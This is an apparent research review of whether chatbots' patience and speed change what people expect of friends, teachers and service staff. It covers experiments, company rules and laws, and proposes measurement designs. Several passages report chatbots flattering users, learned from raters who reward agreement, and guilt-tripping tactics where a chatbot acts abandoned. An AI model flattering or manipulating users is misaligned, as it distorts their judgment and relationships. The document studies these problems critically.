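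*Against Frictionless AI* warns that AI may take away "the loneliness that connects us". Loneliness may well lead people to ring a friend, but the man in Bloom's example has nobody to ring.

It is less clear how much chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that using a chatbot helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. But the benefit it measured over a week was momentary relief after each use. In the three-week Replika trial, users ended up no less lonely than people who played word games. A chatbot that comforts someone for an evening is still worth having, even if the person is lonely again the next day.

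Supporters of prevention can reply that it doesn't require making chatbots less patient. A chatbot can tell a man what day it is 30 times without agreeing with everything he says. This answers most of the objection, because the best evidence of harm is about chatbots affirming their users, not about chatbots always being available.

An AI assistant's patience might itself raise people's standards. Inzlicht and colleagues concede that people could get used to "indefatigable empathy" and then think worse of the more restrained kind that humans offer. In the long run, they say, this could worsen the loneliness that AI was supposed to relieve. For the man with dementia, the assistant's patience creates both the comfort and the risk, so a designer can't remove the risk and keep the comfort. The comfort should probably count for more, because there is better evidence for it.

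Making chatbots less patient could backfire. Gu and colleagues describe a study of economic games with 4,171 participants, in which people who had faced uncooperative bots then cooperated less with other people.

People also seem to judge human and machine sympathy by different standards. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent experiments, found that people still prefer empathy from a human, even when they rate the AI's words as more empathic or have to wait for the human's. One explanation, from Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), is that sympathy from a person helps you predict how close the two of you will be and whether they will stand by you later. A friend who listens after a ten-hour shift gives you a reason to expect their support next year, which a chatbot can't do. If people value friends for this, a tireless machine may do little to raise what they expect of friends,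 though they may still resent having to wait.

### Is prevention paternalistic?

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A chatbot would be doing this if it slipped in remarks about how busy everyone is to make its users more forgiving of their friends. Most users would rightly object if they found out. Such a design could also be dangerous. A woman whose partner belittles her may ask a chatbot whether this is normal, and a chatbot built to keep her expectations low would encourage her to put up with it.

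One reply is that chatbots already steer people. The people who rate a model's answers during training tend to reward agreement, as Gu and colleagues point out, so the model learns to agree. A company that doesn't correct this is still influencing how its users see their friends. That is a good argument for removing the bias towards users, but it doesn't justify adding a bias towards their friends.

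Another reply is that some rules aren't paternalistic because they protect people other than the user. For example, a chatbot that discourages a customer from abusing a receptionist protects the receptionist. This reply works well for rudeness but less well for friendship, because nobody has a duty to find a friend satisfying, and a man who drifts away from a dull friend has not wronged him.

### When is a higher standard fair?

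Designers need a way to tell which standards a chatbot shouldn't encourage and which they should leave alone. One test is whether a rested, competent person in an adequately staffed workplace could meet the standard.

People can reasonably expect respect from human helpers, since a rested nurse can answer a question without contempt. If a patient learns from months of courteous chatbot answers that contempt from a helper isn't normal, the patient is better off, and designers shouldn't try to undo that. But nurses aren't always rested, and a doctor who has nine minutes for each patient may be curt because the clinic has too few doctors. The patient's standard is still fair, though the complaint should go to whoever decides how many doctors to employ.

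Whether it is fair to expect a person to make few errors depends on the error rate expected. Suppose a rested pharmacist makes one mistake in every 1,000 prescriptions and a computer program makes one in 10,000. At 200 prescriptions a day, the pharmacist makes a mistake every 5 days and the program every 50. A customer can fairly expect the pharmacist's rate. The program's rate is too much to ask of a pharmacist working alone, although a pharmacy with enough staff for a second check might reach it. The customer can reasonably want the program to check the prescription as well, but it would be unfair to think less of the pharmacist for making more mistakes than the program.

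A reply at 3 a.m. is too much to expect from a teacher, who needs to sleep then. It is reasonable to expect from a hospital ward, where adequate staffing includes a night shift. Friends are harder to classify because most could take one desperate call at 3 a.m. and recover, but not one every night. The test therefore has to count everything people ask of a helper. A teacher could spend ten minutes on one student's question in an evening, but doing so for 120 students would take 20 hours.

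The test also seems to allow people to expect constant agreement, since a rested friend could meet that standard. To rule this out, "competent" has to include being willing to disagree, as a competent therapist sometimes does. People may reasonably differ over how much a good friend should disagree with them.

Eloquent sympathy is another difficult case. *Reframing the performance and ethics of “empathic” AI* compares AI's apparent superiority at empathy to the wisdom of the crowd, in which a pooled answer beats most individual ones. If that is right, someone who expects a friend to express sympathy as well as a chatbot is comparing one person with a crowd. Few friends could meet that standard consistently, even when well rested.

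### Three duties for designers

A designer might have duties not to flatter users, not to disparage human help, and to actively support users' ties with other people. The case is strongest for the first duty and weakest for the last.

Both critics and defenders of empathic AI have reason to accept the duty not to flatter. Inzlicht and colleagues themselves warned that unconditional empathy might validate someone's wish to exploit the people close to them. Their co-author, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, has since called such empathy "problematic" for moral development, Wallace reports in *Sean Ono Lennon talks human empathy, AI with Harvard fellows*. Dan Jurafsky, who worked on the study of Reddit posts, told Stanford Report that sycophancy is a safety issue and needs regulation.

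Lonely users would lose little under this duty, since assistants could be just as patient without the unearned praise. Many users would miss the praise, but someone who asks whether it was wrong to lie to a girlfriend should get an honest answer. Anyone who just wants cheering up could still ask for that. However, the duty wouldn't change how fast or available chatbots are, and an honest one that answers at midnight might still make a friend seem slow.

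The duty not to disparage human help would stop a chatbot from suggesting, without good reason, that people will let the user down. Copilot came close to this when it offered Catherine Rawson questions to make sure her doctor didn't "gloss over anything". The test of a fair standard helps to set the exceptions. A chatbot should tell a man that his carer's insults are unacceptable, but it shouldn't hint that a friend who slept through his message doesn't care about him. It should also be cautious because it usually has only the user's side of the story. It is hard to call this duty paternalistic, because users remain free to draw their own conclusions about their friends.

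Actively supporting human ties is more ambitious. Gu and colleagues want AI to model good manners, which includes staying polite without being subservient and objecting calmly when users are demeaning. They also want it to be obvious when a human has taken over from a machine. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether such measures would reduce the carry-over, increase it or have some other effect. Tey's experiments give a reason to doubt clear labels, since participants who knew they were talking to an AI were harsher. But hiding the AI is no solution, since even Inzlicht and colleagues, who are among AI's warmest defenders, consider that dishonest and manipulative.

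A chatbot can support a user's relationships with other people without being paternalistic if the user wants that help. If a woman says she misses her sister, helping her write to her sister serves her own goal. Urging every user to talk to family would ignore that some have no family and others have left a violent one. A chatbot that keeps a man with dementia company all afternoon could offer to ring his daughter, if he has one and she would welcome the call. If he has nobody, it should keep talking to him.

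## Which design changes have been tested, and what do companies and laws require?

Researchers have tried making chatbots less flattering, slower and more open about being machines. They mostly measured how people felt about the chatbot, rarely whether people became more patient with one another. Companies and lawmakers have focused on dependence and self-harm. Of the laws below, only China's rules on humanlike AI directly mention damage to users' relationships with other people.

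### Less flattery

A company can make an assistant less flattering through training, for example by no longer rewarding answers just because they agree with the rater. It can also change the instructions it gives the model before each conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues used instructions for their three AIs, which all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same guidance on tone and style. To make the challenging one, they added a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out flaws in the user's reasoning. A company with a billion users would probably prefer to fix flattery in training, because removing it from every answer afterwards, as the researchers did for the neutral AI, costs more and takes longer.

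This is the only design change here that researchers have tested for its effect on people's overall satisfaction with their social lives. Participants with the neutral AI were slightly more satisfied than those with the sycophantic one, but nobody measured how long participants would wait for a friend's reply or how readily they would forgive a friend's mistake.

Letting users choose a style probably won't be enough, since most people who tried all three AIs preferred the sycophantic one. Users can also undo a neutral setting as they talk. For example, a man who has fallen out with his sister may repeat his side of the story until the chatbot agrees with him. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence from real conversations that people push AI towards validating them.

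Removing the flattery may also leave part of the effect in place. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that even an assistant that never flatters may let someone feel understood with hardly any effort if it remembers everything and can read their emails. A friend who has to ask "Which sister?" could then seem like hard work.

Companies may hesitate to cut flattery, because participants found conversations with the sycophantic AI more helpful and felt better after them. But in *CompanionSim* (2026), 628 people in the United States found chatbots that behaved like companions slightly less likeable than other chatbots and trusted their competence slightly less. Ratings fell among women but showed no clear change among men. A company might therefore lose few users by making its assistant act less like a companion, but more by making it agree with them less.

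### Slower replies

If instant answers from AI raise people's standards, a slower AI would lead them to judge slow friends less harshly. Researchers have tested how slower AI responses affect users' opinions of the answers and whether users keep using the AI.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Felicia Tan and colleagues had 240 American adults do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. The same model wrote all the answers, but participants rated them as more thoughtful after a longer wait. The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. The difference between the 2-second and 9-second ratings is about 0.3 standard deviations. Participants also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. They sent about as many prompts whatever the wait,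 and they didn't report clearly more frustration when it was longer.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied delays outside the laboratory. It used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, typically over 4.3 seconds, while stored answers appeared in full in about 0.3 seconds.

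Visitors liked the instant answers less. The 265 texts that had received votes in both forms won an average of 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the texts superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared at once.

Once an answer was appearing on the screen, a longer wait brought no detectable benefit. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers did not get more votes, and each doubling of the wait cut the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Most of that drop came from very long waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, visitors asked a second question 3.6 points less often than in the fastest tenth. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found the same pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, where people were less likely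 to continue the conversation after busy servers had slowed a reply.

People seem to tolerate less delay in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to virtual reality characters that paused for 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds before answering. Delays beyond 4 seconds made the experience worse. It helped if the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see", but a loading icon with a sound made no clear difference.

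None of these researchers measured users' patience with people, and the delays users would tolerate from a chatbot are probably too short to affect it. Suppose a student's standard for reply times is a weighted average in which the chatbot counts for a fifth and people, who take 12 hours, count for the rest. With a 2-second chatbot, her standard is about 9 hours and 36 minutes. Slowing the chatbot to 20 seconds adds 3.6 seconds to that. For her standard to reach 11 hours, the chatbot would have to take 7 hours to answer, and she would stop using it long before then.

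A slower chatbot could still help indirectly, because people who come to see a pause as a sign of thought may also assume that a slow human helper is thinking. But this would do little for a teacher who answers at noon because she was asleep and then in class. The effect may also wear off, since Tan and colleagues expect people to read less into delays as they get used to faster models.

Slowing an AI down on purpose can also deceive or harm people. Users may trust a wrong answer more if they think the AI paused to reason carefully, and someone with an urgent medical question could be harmed by the wait. Tan and colleagues suggest that designers who use delays to influence users should tell them about the delays or let them control the pace.

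### Break reminders and time limits

A break reminder suggests stopping during a long session, while a time limit ends the session. Either could help if people become impatient because they lack practice with one another, provided they spend the time they save with other people rather than, say, watching videos. Both should help less if AI instead makes people impatient by raising their comparison level, the standard by which they judge help. Even a few very good answers at midnight could raise a student's standard.

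Few trials seem to have tested break reminders directly, and research on dependence gives some reason to doubt reminders based on session length. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use chatbots, and how their use changes over time, may be better signs of dependence than session length.

For example, a reminder set for two hours of continuous use would appear for a man who spends one long evening a year planning a holiday with a chatbot, but not for a woman who opens one 40 times a day for three minutes, even though she uses it for two hours every day. Her expectations are probably more at risk, because she gets an instant answer 40 times a day. A reminder triggered by frequent or growing use would be more likely to reach her, but the company would have to monitor her habits more closely.

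### Reminders that the AI is not human

Telling users they are talking to a machine is simple, but most already know. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the 509 people who saw no label correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. About 30% of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

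The same study found that a chatbot became less persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them. Telling people how an AI tends to behave may therefore be more useful than telling them that it is an AI. For flattery, that would mean telling users that the assistant tends to take their side.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They think it may make isolated people feel lonelier, by reminding them that their only source of support isn't a person. They also argue that many people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge or tease them. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) offers some support for this. People who saw AI as both non-human and similar to themselves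 in how it thinks tended to confide in it more deeply, though confiding may also have changed how they saw it. If the argument is right, reminders could draw some users closer to the AI.

A reminder could instead explain the AI's patience by saying that it never gets tired and has no needs of its own. In Kim and McGill's experiments, participants saw people as more human after reading about a robot with superhuman vision, so stressing abilities that people lack might restore some respect for people. But it might also raise the standard people are held to. After reading that a companion device never gets tired, the daughter of a man with dementia may understand why his care worker sighs, or she may want a care worker who is as patient as the device.

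In experiments by Tey and colleagues, people judged a stranger's work more harshly if they knew they had been chatting with an AI, which suggests that the second reaction is a real risk. A reminder that explains the human helper's situation might be safer. "Your teacher has 120 students and needs to sleep" gives a student a reason to accept a late reply, while "I never sleep" mainly advertises the chatbot. But a student who had only asked about statistics might find the remark about her teacher patronising.

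### Pointing users to people

A chatbot can suggest that a user talk to someone else, or help the user prepare for that conversation. *INTIMA* (2025) is a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) that covers such suggestions. It checks whether a model's answers direct users to other people and state that a chatbot can't replace a professional. It also checks whether they present the chatbot as better than human company or try to keep the user talking. A good score shows that a model gives sensible advice, but not whether users follow it or whether those who do are happier with the help they get.

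There is more evidence on helping people prepare. In Tao and colleagues' hospital trial, patients found the specialist more attentive after a chatbot had passed on their medical history. Chow and colleagues found that office workers were more willing to ask a colleague for help when the colleague could see what they had already tried with AI.

In both cases, the design gave the human helper useful information, so it may have led to better help, or the hope of it, without making anyone more tolerant. That may be enough, since patients benefit from better care even if they don't become more tolerant.

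Chatbots could also protect helpers from pressure to reply quickly. When a student asks for help with a midnight email to her teacher, the chatbot could suggest adding that there is no need to answer tonight. Giurge and Bohns found that a short note like this made people think they had longer to reply. Writing the note might also remind the student that she can wait, but Giurge and Bohns didn't test that.

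### Telling customers who is replying and when

Companies that use customer service chatbots could tell customers when a person takes over and how long the next reply will take. A handover notice might have helped at the meal delivery company that Zhang and Narayandas studied, where customers whose chatbot had failed mistook fast human agents for another bot. With such a notice, companies would not need to slow agents down to make them seem human.

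Telling customers how long they will wait corrects their predictions, so a customer told to expect a reply in ten minutes needn't be disappointed when it takes eight. But if the company says five minutes and takes eight, it has broken a promise, and the estimate may do more harm than good. Even an accurate estimate may not change how quickly customers think staff should reply.

Companies could also show customers what is happening while they wait. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe earlier experiments by Buell and Norton with simulated travel and dating websites. People valued the service more when they could see what the site was doing, such as which airlines it was searching, even though the results were the same. This held for waits of 10 to 60 seconds, although people tended to value the service less as the wait grew. A message that an agent is reading the customer's order history might have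 a similar effect, and would draw attention to the agent's effort instead of the delay. Because those experiments used websites, the idea would still need to be tested with human staff.

### What companies and laws target

Companies and lawmakers have had other aims than keeping people patient with human helpers, as the table shows.

| Rules | Status | Main targets | Closest they come to expectations of people |
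|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Published January 2026 | Flattery and unhealthy reliance | Helping users find other support |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Section on real-world ties added October 2025 | Flattery, isolation and emotional reliance | Supporting users' ties with other people |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Self-harm, and forgetting that the AI is a machine | Nothing specific |
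| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Self-harm and children's safety | Nothing specific |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Dependence, manipulation and children's safety, among others | A ban on some damage to real relationships |

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping that person find other sources of support.

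OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also tells them not to be sycophantic. Its section on real-world ties says they should support users' connections to the wider world and avoid making users more isolated. When OpenAI added this section, it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The same share of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million people. OpenAI also said it would test future models for emotional reliance as part of its standard safety checks.

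Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) tested whether the form of a conversation affects reliance on a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, they randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Some people typed and others spoke to a neutral or an engaging voice, and the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the format nor the type of conversation had a clear effect on loneliness, emotional dependence or how much people socialised. The trial did not measure how satisfied participants were with the people they saw.

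Both companies' rules could restrain a chatbot that belittled a user's friends or urged the user to stay at home. They would do much less about an honest chatbot that encourages friendship but still answers faster than any friend can.

### California and New York

California's governor approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). Companies that run companion chatbots must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. They must report the number of crisis referrals to the state each year, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains, but they don't have to report anything about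 users' friendships.

An earlier draft went further, requiring a reminder that the chatbot isn't human at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that, for users of all ages, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, some lonely adults may be better off without these reminders. A follow-up bill on children's safety, SB 1119, passed the Assembly on 31 August 2026 and went back to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

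New York's law, S3008C, also requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 restrict some manipulative tactics with minors, such as messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user has abandoned it. These limits could make it easier for a teenager to leave a chatbot and see friends, but they wouldn't make the friends seem more patient.

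### China's rules on humanlike AI

China's rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character and offer ongoing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation, gives the full text. Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so excessively that the users become dependent and their real relationships are damaged. Under Article 10, providers must not aim to replace social interaction. Providers must also remind users after every two hours of continuous use to watch their time, and they may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

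*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of these rules with the New York and California laws. According to the paper, American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide how close to get to it, intervening only for extreme risks such as suicide. Chinese regulators see users as vulnerable and treat artificial intimacy as a risk to social relationships more widely.

Article 8 comes closer than any of the American laws to addressing the worry that AI helpers will change what people expect from human ones. A chatbot might well violate it by agreeing with everything a woman said until she lost patience with her friends. But the article is about pandering, so it probably wouldn't apply to an honest chatbot that made her friends seem slow by always being available.

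The rules also exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, as long as these don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. They therefore wouldn't apply to a chatbot that helps a student with statistics at midnight, or to a shop's chatbot that makes its staff seem slow. Article 6 encourages providers to develop AI companionship for older people, so the government doesn't oppose such companionship in general.

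In response, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, shut down user-created characters around the day the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Just Security reports that some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives or partners, while some parents were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app. All three companies kept their general-purpose assistants, so people who had lost a companion could still get an instant answer at any hour.

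## How could a change in expectations be measured?

Suppose students at a university rate their teachers' help 7.8 out of 10 one year and 7.2 two years later, after most of the students have started using chatbots. The students' standards may have risen. But the teachers may have become slower, perhaps because the university has cut staff. Or the students' standards and the teachers' speed may both be the same, but students now take their easy questions to a chatbot and bring only the hard ones to a teacher.

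Harder questions could explain the whole drop. Suppose students rate help with an easy question at 8.8 and help with a hard one at 6.8. If half of their questions are hard, the average is 7.8. If AI answers enough of the easy ones that 80% of the questions left for teachers are hard, the average falls to 7.2, even though the teachers' help and the students' standards haven't changed.

Researchers could compare only questions of equal difficulty, as judged by someone who doesn't know which students use AI. This comparison works less well if AI users bring different kinds of questions, such as how to fix code that a chatbot wrote. A safer method is to give everyone the same help with the same problem, or to have everyone judge the same description of help.

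### Separating dissatisfaction from impatience

A simple model distinguishes people who are less satisfied with human helpers in general from people who are less patient with them:

satisfaction = a + b × delay + c × AI use + e × (delay × AI use)

Delay is in hours, and AI use is 1 for someone who uses AI and 0 for someone who doesn't. The constant a is how satisfied a non-user would be with an instant reply, and b is how much each hour of waiting changes a non-user's satisfaction. The coefficient c is the difference in satisfaction between users and non-users when there is no delay. The interaction coefficient, e, is the extra change in satisfaction per hour of waiting among AI users. If e is negative, each hour of waiting lowers their satisfaction more than it lowers that of non-users.

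Suppose a is 9, b is −0.1, c is −0.5 and e is −0.05:

| Delay | Non-users' satisfaction | AI users' satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 hours | 7.8 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 24 hours | 6.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Each hour of waiting lowers the score by 0.1 points for non-users and 0.15 points for AI users. The gap between the two groups is 0.5 points from c, however long the wait, plus 0.05 points from e for each hour.

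If c were negative and e were zero, AI users would be less pleased with human help but no less tolerant of waiting for it. One would expect this if AI had raised their comparison level. If c were zero and e were negative, they would be as happy as anyone else with a prompt reply but would lose patience faster. A survey that only asks how satisfied people are can't distinguish these cases. If every teacher took 12 hours, a c of −1.1 with no interaction would produce the same answers as the numbers in the table.

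Researchers therefore need to vary the delay, preferably at random. When teachers decide how quickly to reply, they often take longer to answer hard questions. If AI users ask harder questions than other students, the slow replies they get may disappoint them for reasons other than the wait, and e will look negative even if they are perfectly patient.

Testing only two delays may also miss a change in expectations. Suppose AI moves people's reference point from 24 hours to 8, and each hour past that point lowers satisfaction twice as much as an hour before it. An experiment comparing replies after 1 and 4 hours would find no difference in patience, because neither group has reached its reference point. Comparing 30 and 40 hours would also show no difference, because both groups have passed theirs. The change would show up only if the longer delay were over 8 hours and the shorter one under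 24. Testing several delays makes the change harder to miss and shows where satisfaction starts to fall faster.

The same model works for error and absence if hours are replaced with the number of mistakes or the number of times the helper was unavailable. To compare sensitivity to delay, error and absence, researchers should divide e by b. If an hour's delay lowers the score by 0.1 points among non-users and 0.15 among AI users, AI users are 50% more sensitive to delay. If a mistake lowers it by 1.0 points among non-users and 1.1 among AI users, AI users are only 10% more sensitive to mistakes. Since chatbots are more impressive for speed than for accuracy, the proportional rise should be larger for delay.

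Absence is harder to separate from delay, because a teacher who is away also replies late. A study could keep the wait the same and change the explanation. Some students would get an automatic message on Friday saying the teacher is away until Monday, and others would hear nothing until Monday.

### Rating the same described helper

Researchers could ask people to rate a written description of a teacher, then ask again a year later. The teacher's speed and the difficulty of the questions the teacher receives stay the same in the description, so if people rate it lower the second time, the people must have changed. Survey researchers call such descriptions anchoring vignettes.

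King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed the method because people can mean different things by the same answer. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office.

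The respondents also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, at one extreme, had neighbours who were about to elect a candidate who had promised to deal with the problem. Moses, at the other, couldn't vote and "suffers in silence". 40% of the Chinese respondents thought they had less say than Moses. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's own answer with their ratings of these five people, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

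King and colleagues wanted to remove differences in standards in order to compare political conditions. A study of AI would use the same ratings for the opposite purpose, because the change in standards is what it is looking for. It could go like this:

1. A student rates how promptly her own teacher replies, from 1 to 5.
2. She rates three described teachers on the same scale. One replies to a midnight email within an hour, one at noon the next day and one after three days.
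3. She does both again some months later, with new names in the descriptions so that she is less likely to remember her answers.

| | Replies in an hour | Replies at noon | Replies in three days | Her own teacher | Her own teacher's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Level with the noon reply |
| Later, if her standard has risen | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Level with the noon reply |
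| Later, if her teacher is slower | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Between noon and three days |

Suppose a student's rating of her own teacher falls from 4 to 3, either because her standard has risen or because the teacher has become slower. If her standard has risen, her ratings of the teachers described to her fall too, and her own teacher keeps the same position among them. If her teacher has become slower, only her own teacher's rating falls. That could also happen if her questions have got harder and take longer to answer, so researchers would still need a record of what she asked.

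The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for their own helper as for the described ones, and that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. The student might break the first assumption by forgiving her own teacher, whom she likes, for a delay that she would hold against a stranger. Using AI might affect the second, because a heavy user may assume that the teacher in the description could have drafted a reply with a chatbot in two minutes. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell, 2011) tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their own physical and mental functioning. It rejected both, although the first passed a less demanding test for mental functioning. Descriptions of a reply time may be easier to agree on than descriptions of health, but researchers should check.

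Researchers measuring a change in standards also face the possibility that someone has become a harsher rater of everything. They can check by adding descriptions of something AI gives people no reason to judge differently, such as the cleanliness of a hospital room. If ratings of a clean room fall as much as ratings of a slow reply, AI has probably not changed what people expect of helpers in particular.

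Suitable descriptions already exist in the World Health Survey, which in 2002 and 2003 asked people in 70 countries to rate their own health care and that of imaginary patients. One patient, Rose, couldn't read, and her doctor sent her away with a piece of paper without telling her what it said. Other descriptions covered waiting times and clean rooms. *Vignettes and health systems responsiveness in cross-country comparative analyses* (Rice, Robone and Smith, 2012) used the answers to adjust for different standards across 54 countries, which changed the countries' rankings considerably. Asking people to rate the same descriptions today would show how standards have shifted since before chatbots, though a lot besides AI has changed in two decades.

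Descriptions can also test whether people hold humans and machines to separate standards. *Anchoring vignettes as a method to address implicit gender bias* used 320 surveys about doctors' listening, time or courtesy, half describing a male doctor and half a female one. Similarly, researchers could tell half the participants that a reply that took two hours came from a person, and the other half that it came from a chatbot.

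### Asking people directly

Researchers can also ask people how soon they think a teacher will reply, how soon they hope for a reply, and how late a reply can be and still be acceptable. The last two answers mark the ends of the zone of tolerance. "Acceptable" is ambiguous, so it would be better to ask separately how long people would wait before they felt let down and how long before they asked someone else.

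These questions cost little to ask, but many people have never thought about their limits and may give whatever answer sounds reasonable. The answers will also range from minutes to weeks, so one person who says "a month" could dominate the average. Researchers can avoid this by analysing the logarithm of the time, which treats a fall from 24 hours to 12 the same as a fall from 2 hours to 1.

Predictions are easier to check than norms because researchers can compare them with what happens. *Expectations and Realities in Primary Care Appointment Access in the United States* (2026) combined a survey of what patients expect with a field experiment on physicians. With both kinds of data, researchers can tell whether patients expect too much or appointments have become harder to get.

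Another way is to ask the same people before and after they get help. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people predicted how supportive a person and an AI would be, then talked to one of them for five minutes about an emotional experience. People who had wanted to talk to a person, and did, found that person less supportive than they had predicted (d = 0.38). This directly measures disconfirmation, the gap between prediction and experience. Repeating the measurement over several months could show whether that gap grows as people use AI more or shrinks as they correct their predictions. However, the human listener was a stranger, and people may predict their friends' behaviour better.

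### What people will pay, and when they hang up

What people do may be more informative than what they say. A choice task can measure, in money, how much people dislike waiting. Suppose participants can earn $2.00 if they wait 10 minutes for a person's answer or $1.70 if they wait 5. Someone who finds the two equally attractive would give up 6 cents to avoid each extra minute of waiting. If three months of using a chatbot raises that to 9 cents, waiting for a person has become 50% more unpleasant.

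Kagan and colleagues ran choice experiments with chatbots and live agents, including one version that didn't mention people or machines. A study of AI users could copy that version to find out whether they have become impatient with people or with waiting in general. People avoided the chatbot more when research assistants played the live agents, or when participants had to stay physically engaged throughout the wait for an agent, so an experiment that only describes the helpers might miss part of the effect.

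Companies with phone lines can also measure how long callers wait before hanging up. It is better to track the share of people still waiting who hang up in each minute than to average the waits of those who hang up. The average is misleading because it leaves out patient callers whom an agent reached first. Suppose 100 people call and 10 hang up in the first minute. Agents then answer 40, and 5 of the remaining 50 hang up in the second minute. Half as many people hung up in the second minute, but callers were no more patient, since the rate was 10% both times.

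If AI makes people less patient, this rate should rise among customers who have been given AI service elsewhere in the company. But it might also rise because they can now ask a chatbot instead, even if the wait bothers them no more than before. The most useful calls to study are therefore those about problems only a person can solve, such as a disputed payment that staff must approve.

### Meeting a slow or mistaken helper

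The most realistic test would have participants work with a real person who is slow or makes a mistake. A research assistant could help with a task over live chat, following a script that sets when to reply and whether to give a wrong answer. The assistant shouldn't know which participants have been using AI. Researchers could then count the reminders and rude messages participants send, measure how much of a small bonus they share with the assistant, and record whether they choose the same assistant again.

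Such a session could follow the structure of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In that experiment, 354 people attempted 15 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, and it would give them the answer if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three. People who had used the AI did worse on those problems and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout.

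To study tolerance, the researchers could replace the AI with a human tutor who takes 90 seconds to answer each question. If participants who had used the AI were harsher on the tutor than those who hadn't, the AI might have changed their standard. But they might just be annoyed at losing a useful tool. A third group could help separate these explanations by losing something equally useful that isn't a fast helper, such as a calculator.

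Behaviour can also mislead, because people who resent a slow helper may still be polite, as most of the children were when an unfamiliar researcher slowed down. Researchers should therefore collect people's private ratings as well as observing their behaviour.

### A trial that varies one trait at a time

The best evidence would come from a randomised trial with several kinds of AI and a group without any. Suppose researchers vary three traits:

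- **Patience:** the AI explains things as often as the user likes, or becomes curt after the second request.
- **Speed:** it answers in seconds or after several minutes.
- **Availability:** it works at any hour or only from nine to five.

Varying the AI's patience, speed and availability separately makes eight kinds of AI. Every participant counts towards all three comparisons, since half of them have a patient AI, half have a fast one and half have one that is always available. Kirk and colleagues used this approach in one trial, varying their chatbot's warmth, its memory of earlier conversations and the topic of conversation.

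However, testing only two levels of a trait may not be enough. Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of warmth and found that people liked moderately warm chatbots best and became most attached to them. If patience works the same way, comparing a very patient AI with a very curt one could miss an effect that peaks at moderate patience.

Researchers also have to check that participants notice the difference in speed. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, about 27% of people reported noticing a delay when the chatbot took 2 seconds to start answering, 66% when it took 9, and 82% when it took 20. A trial that used short delays could therefore find no effect even if speed matters when people notice it.

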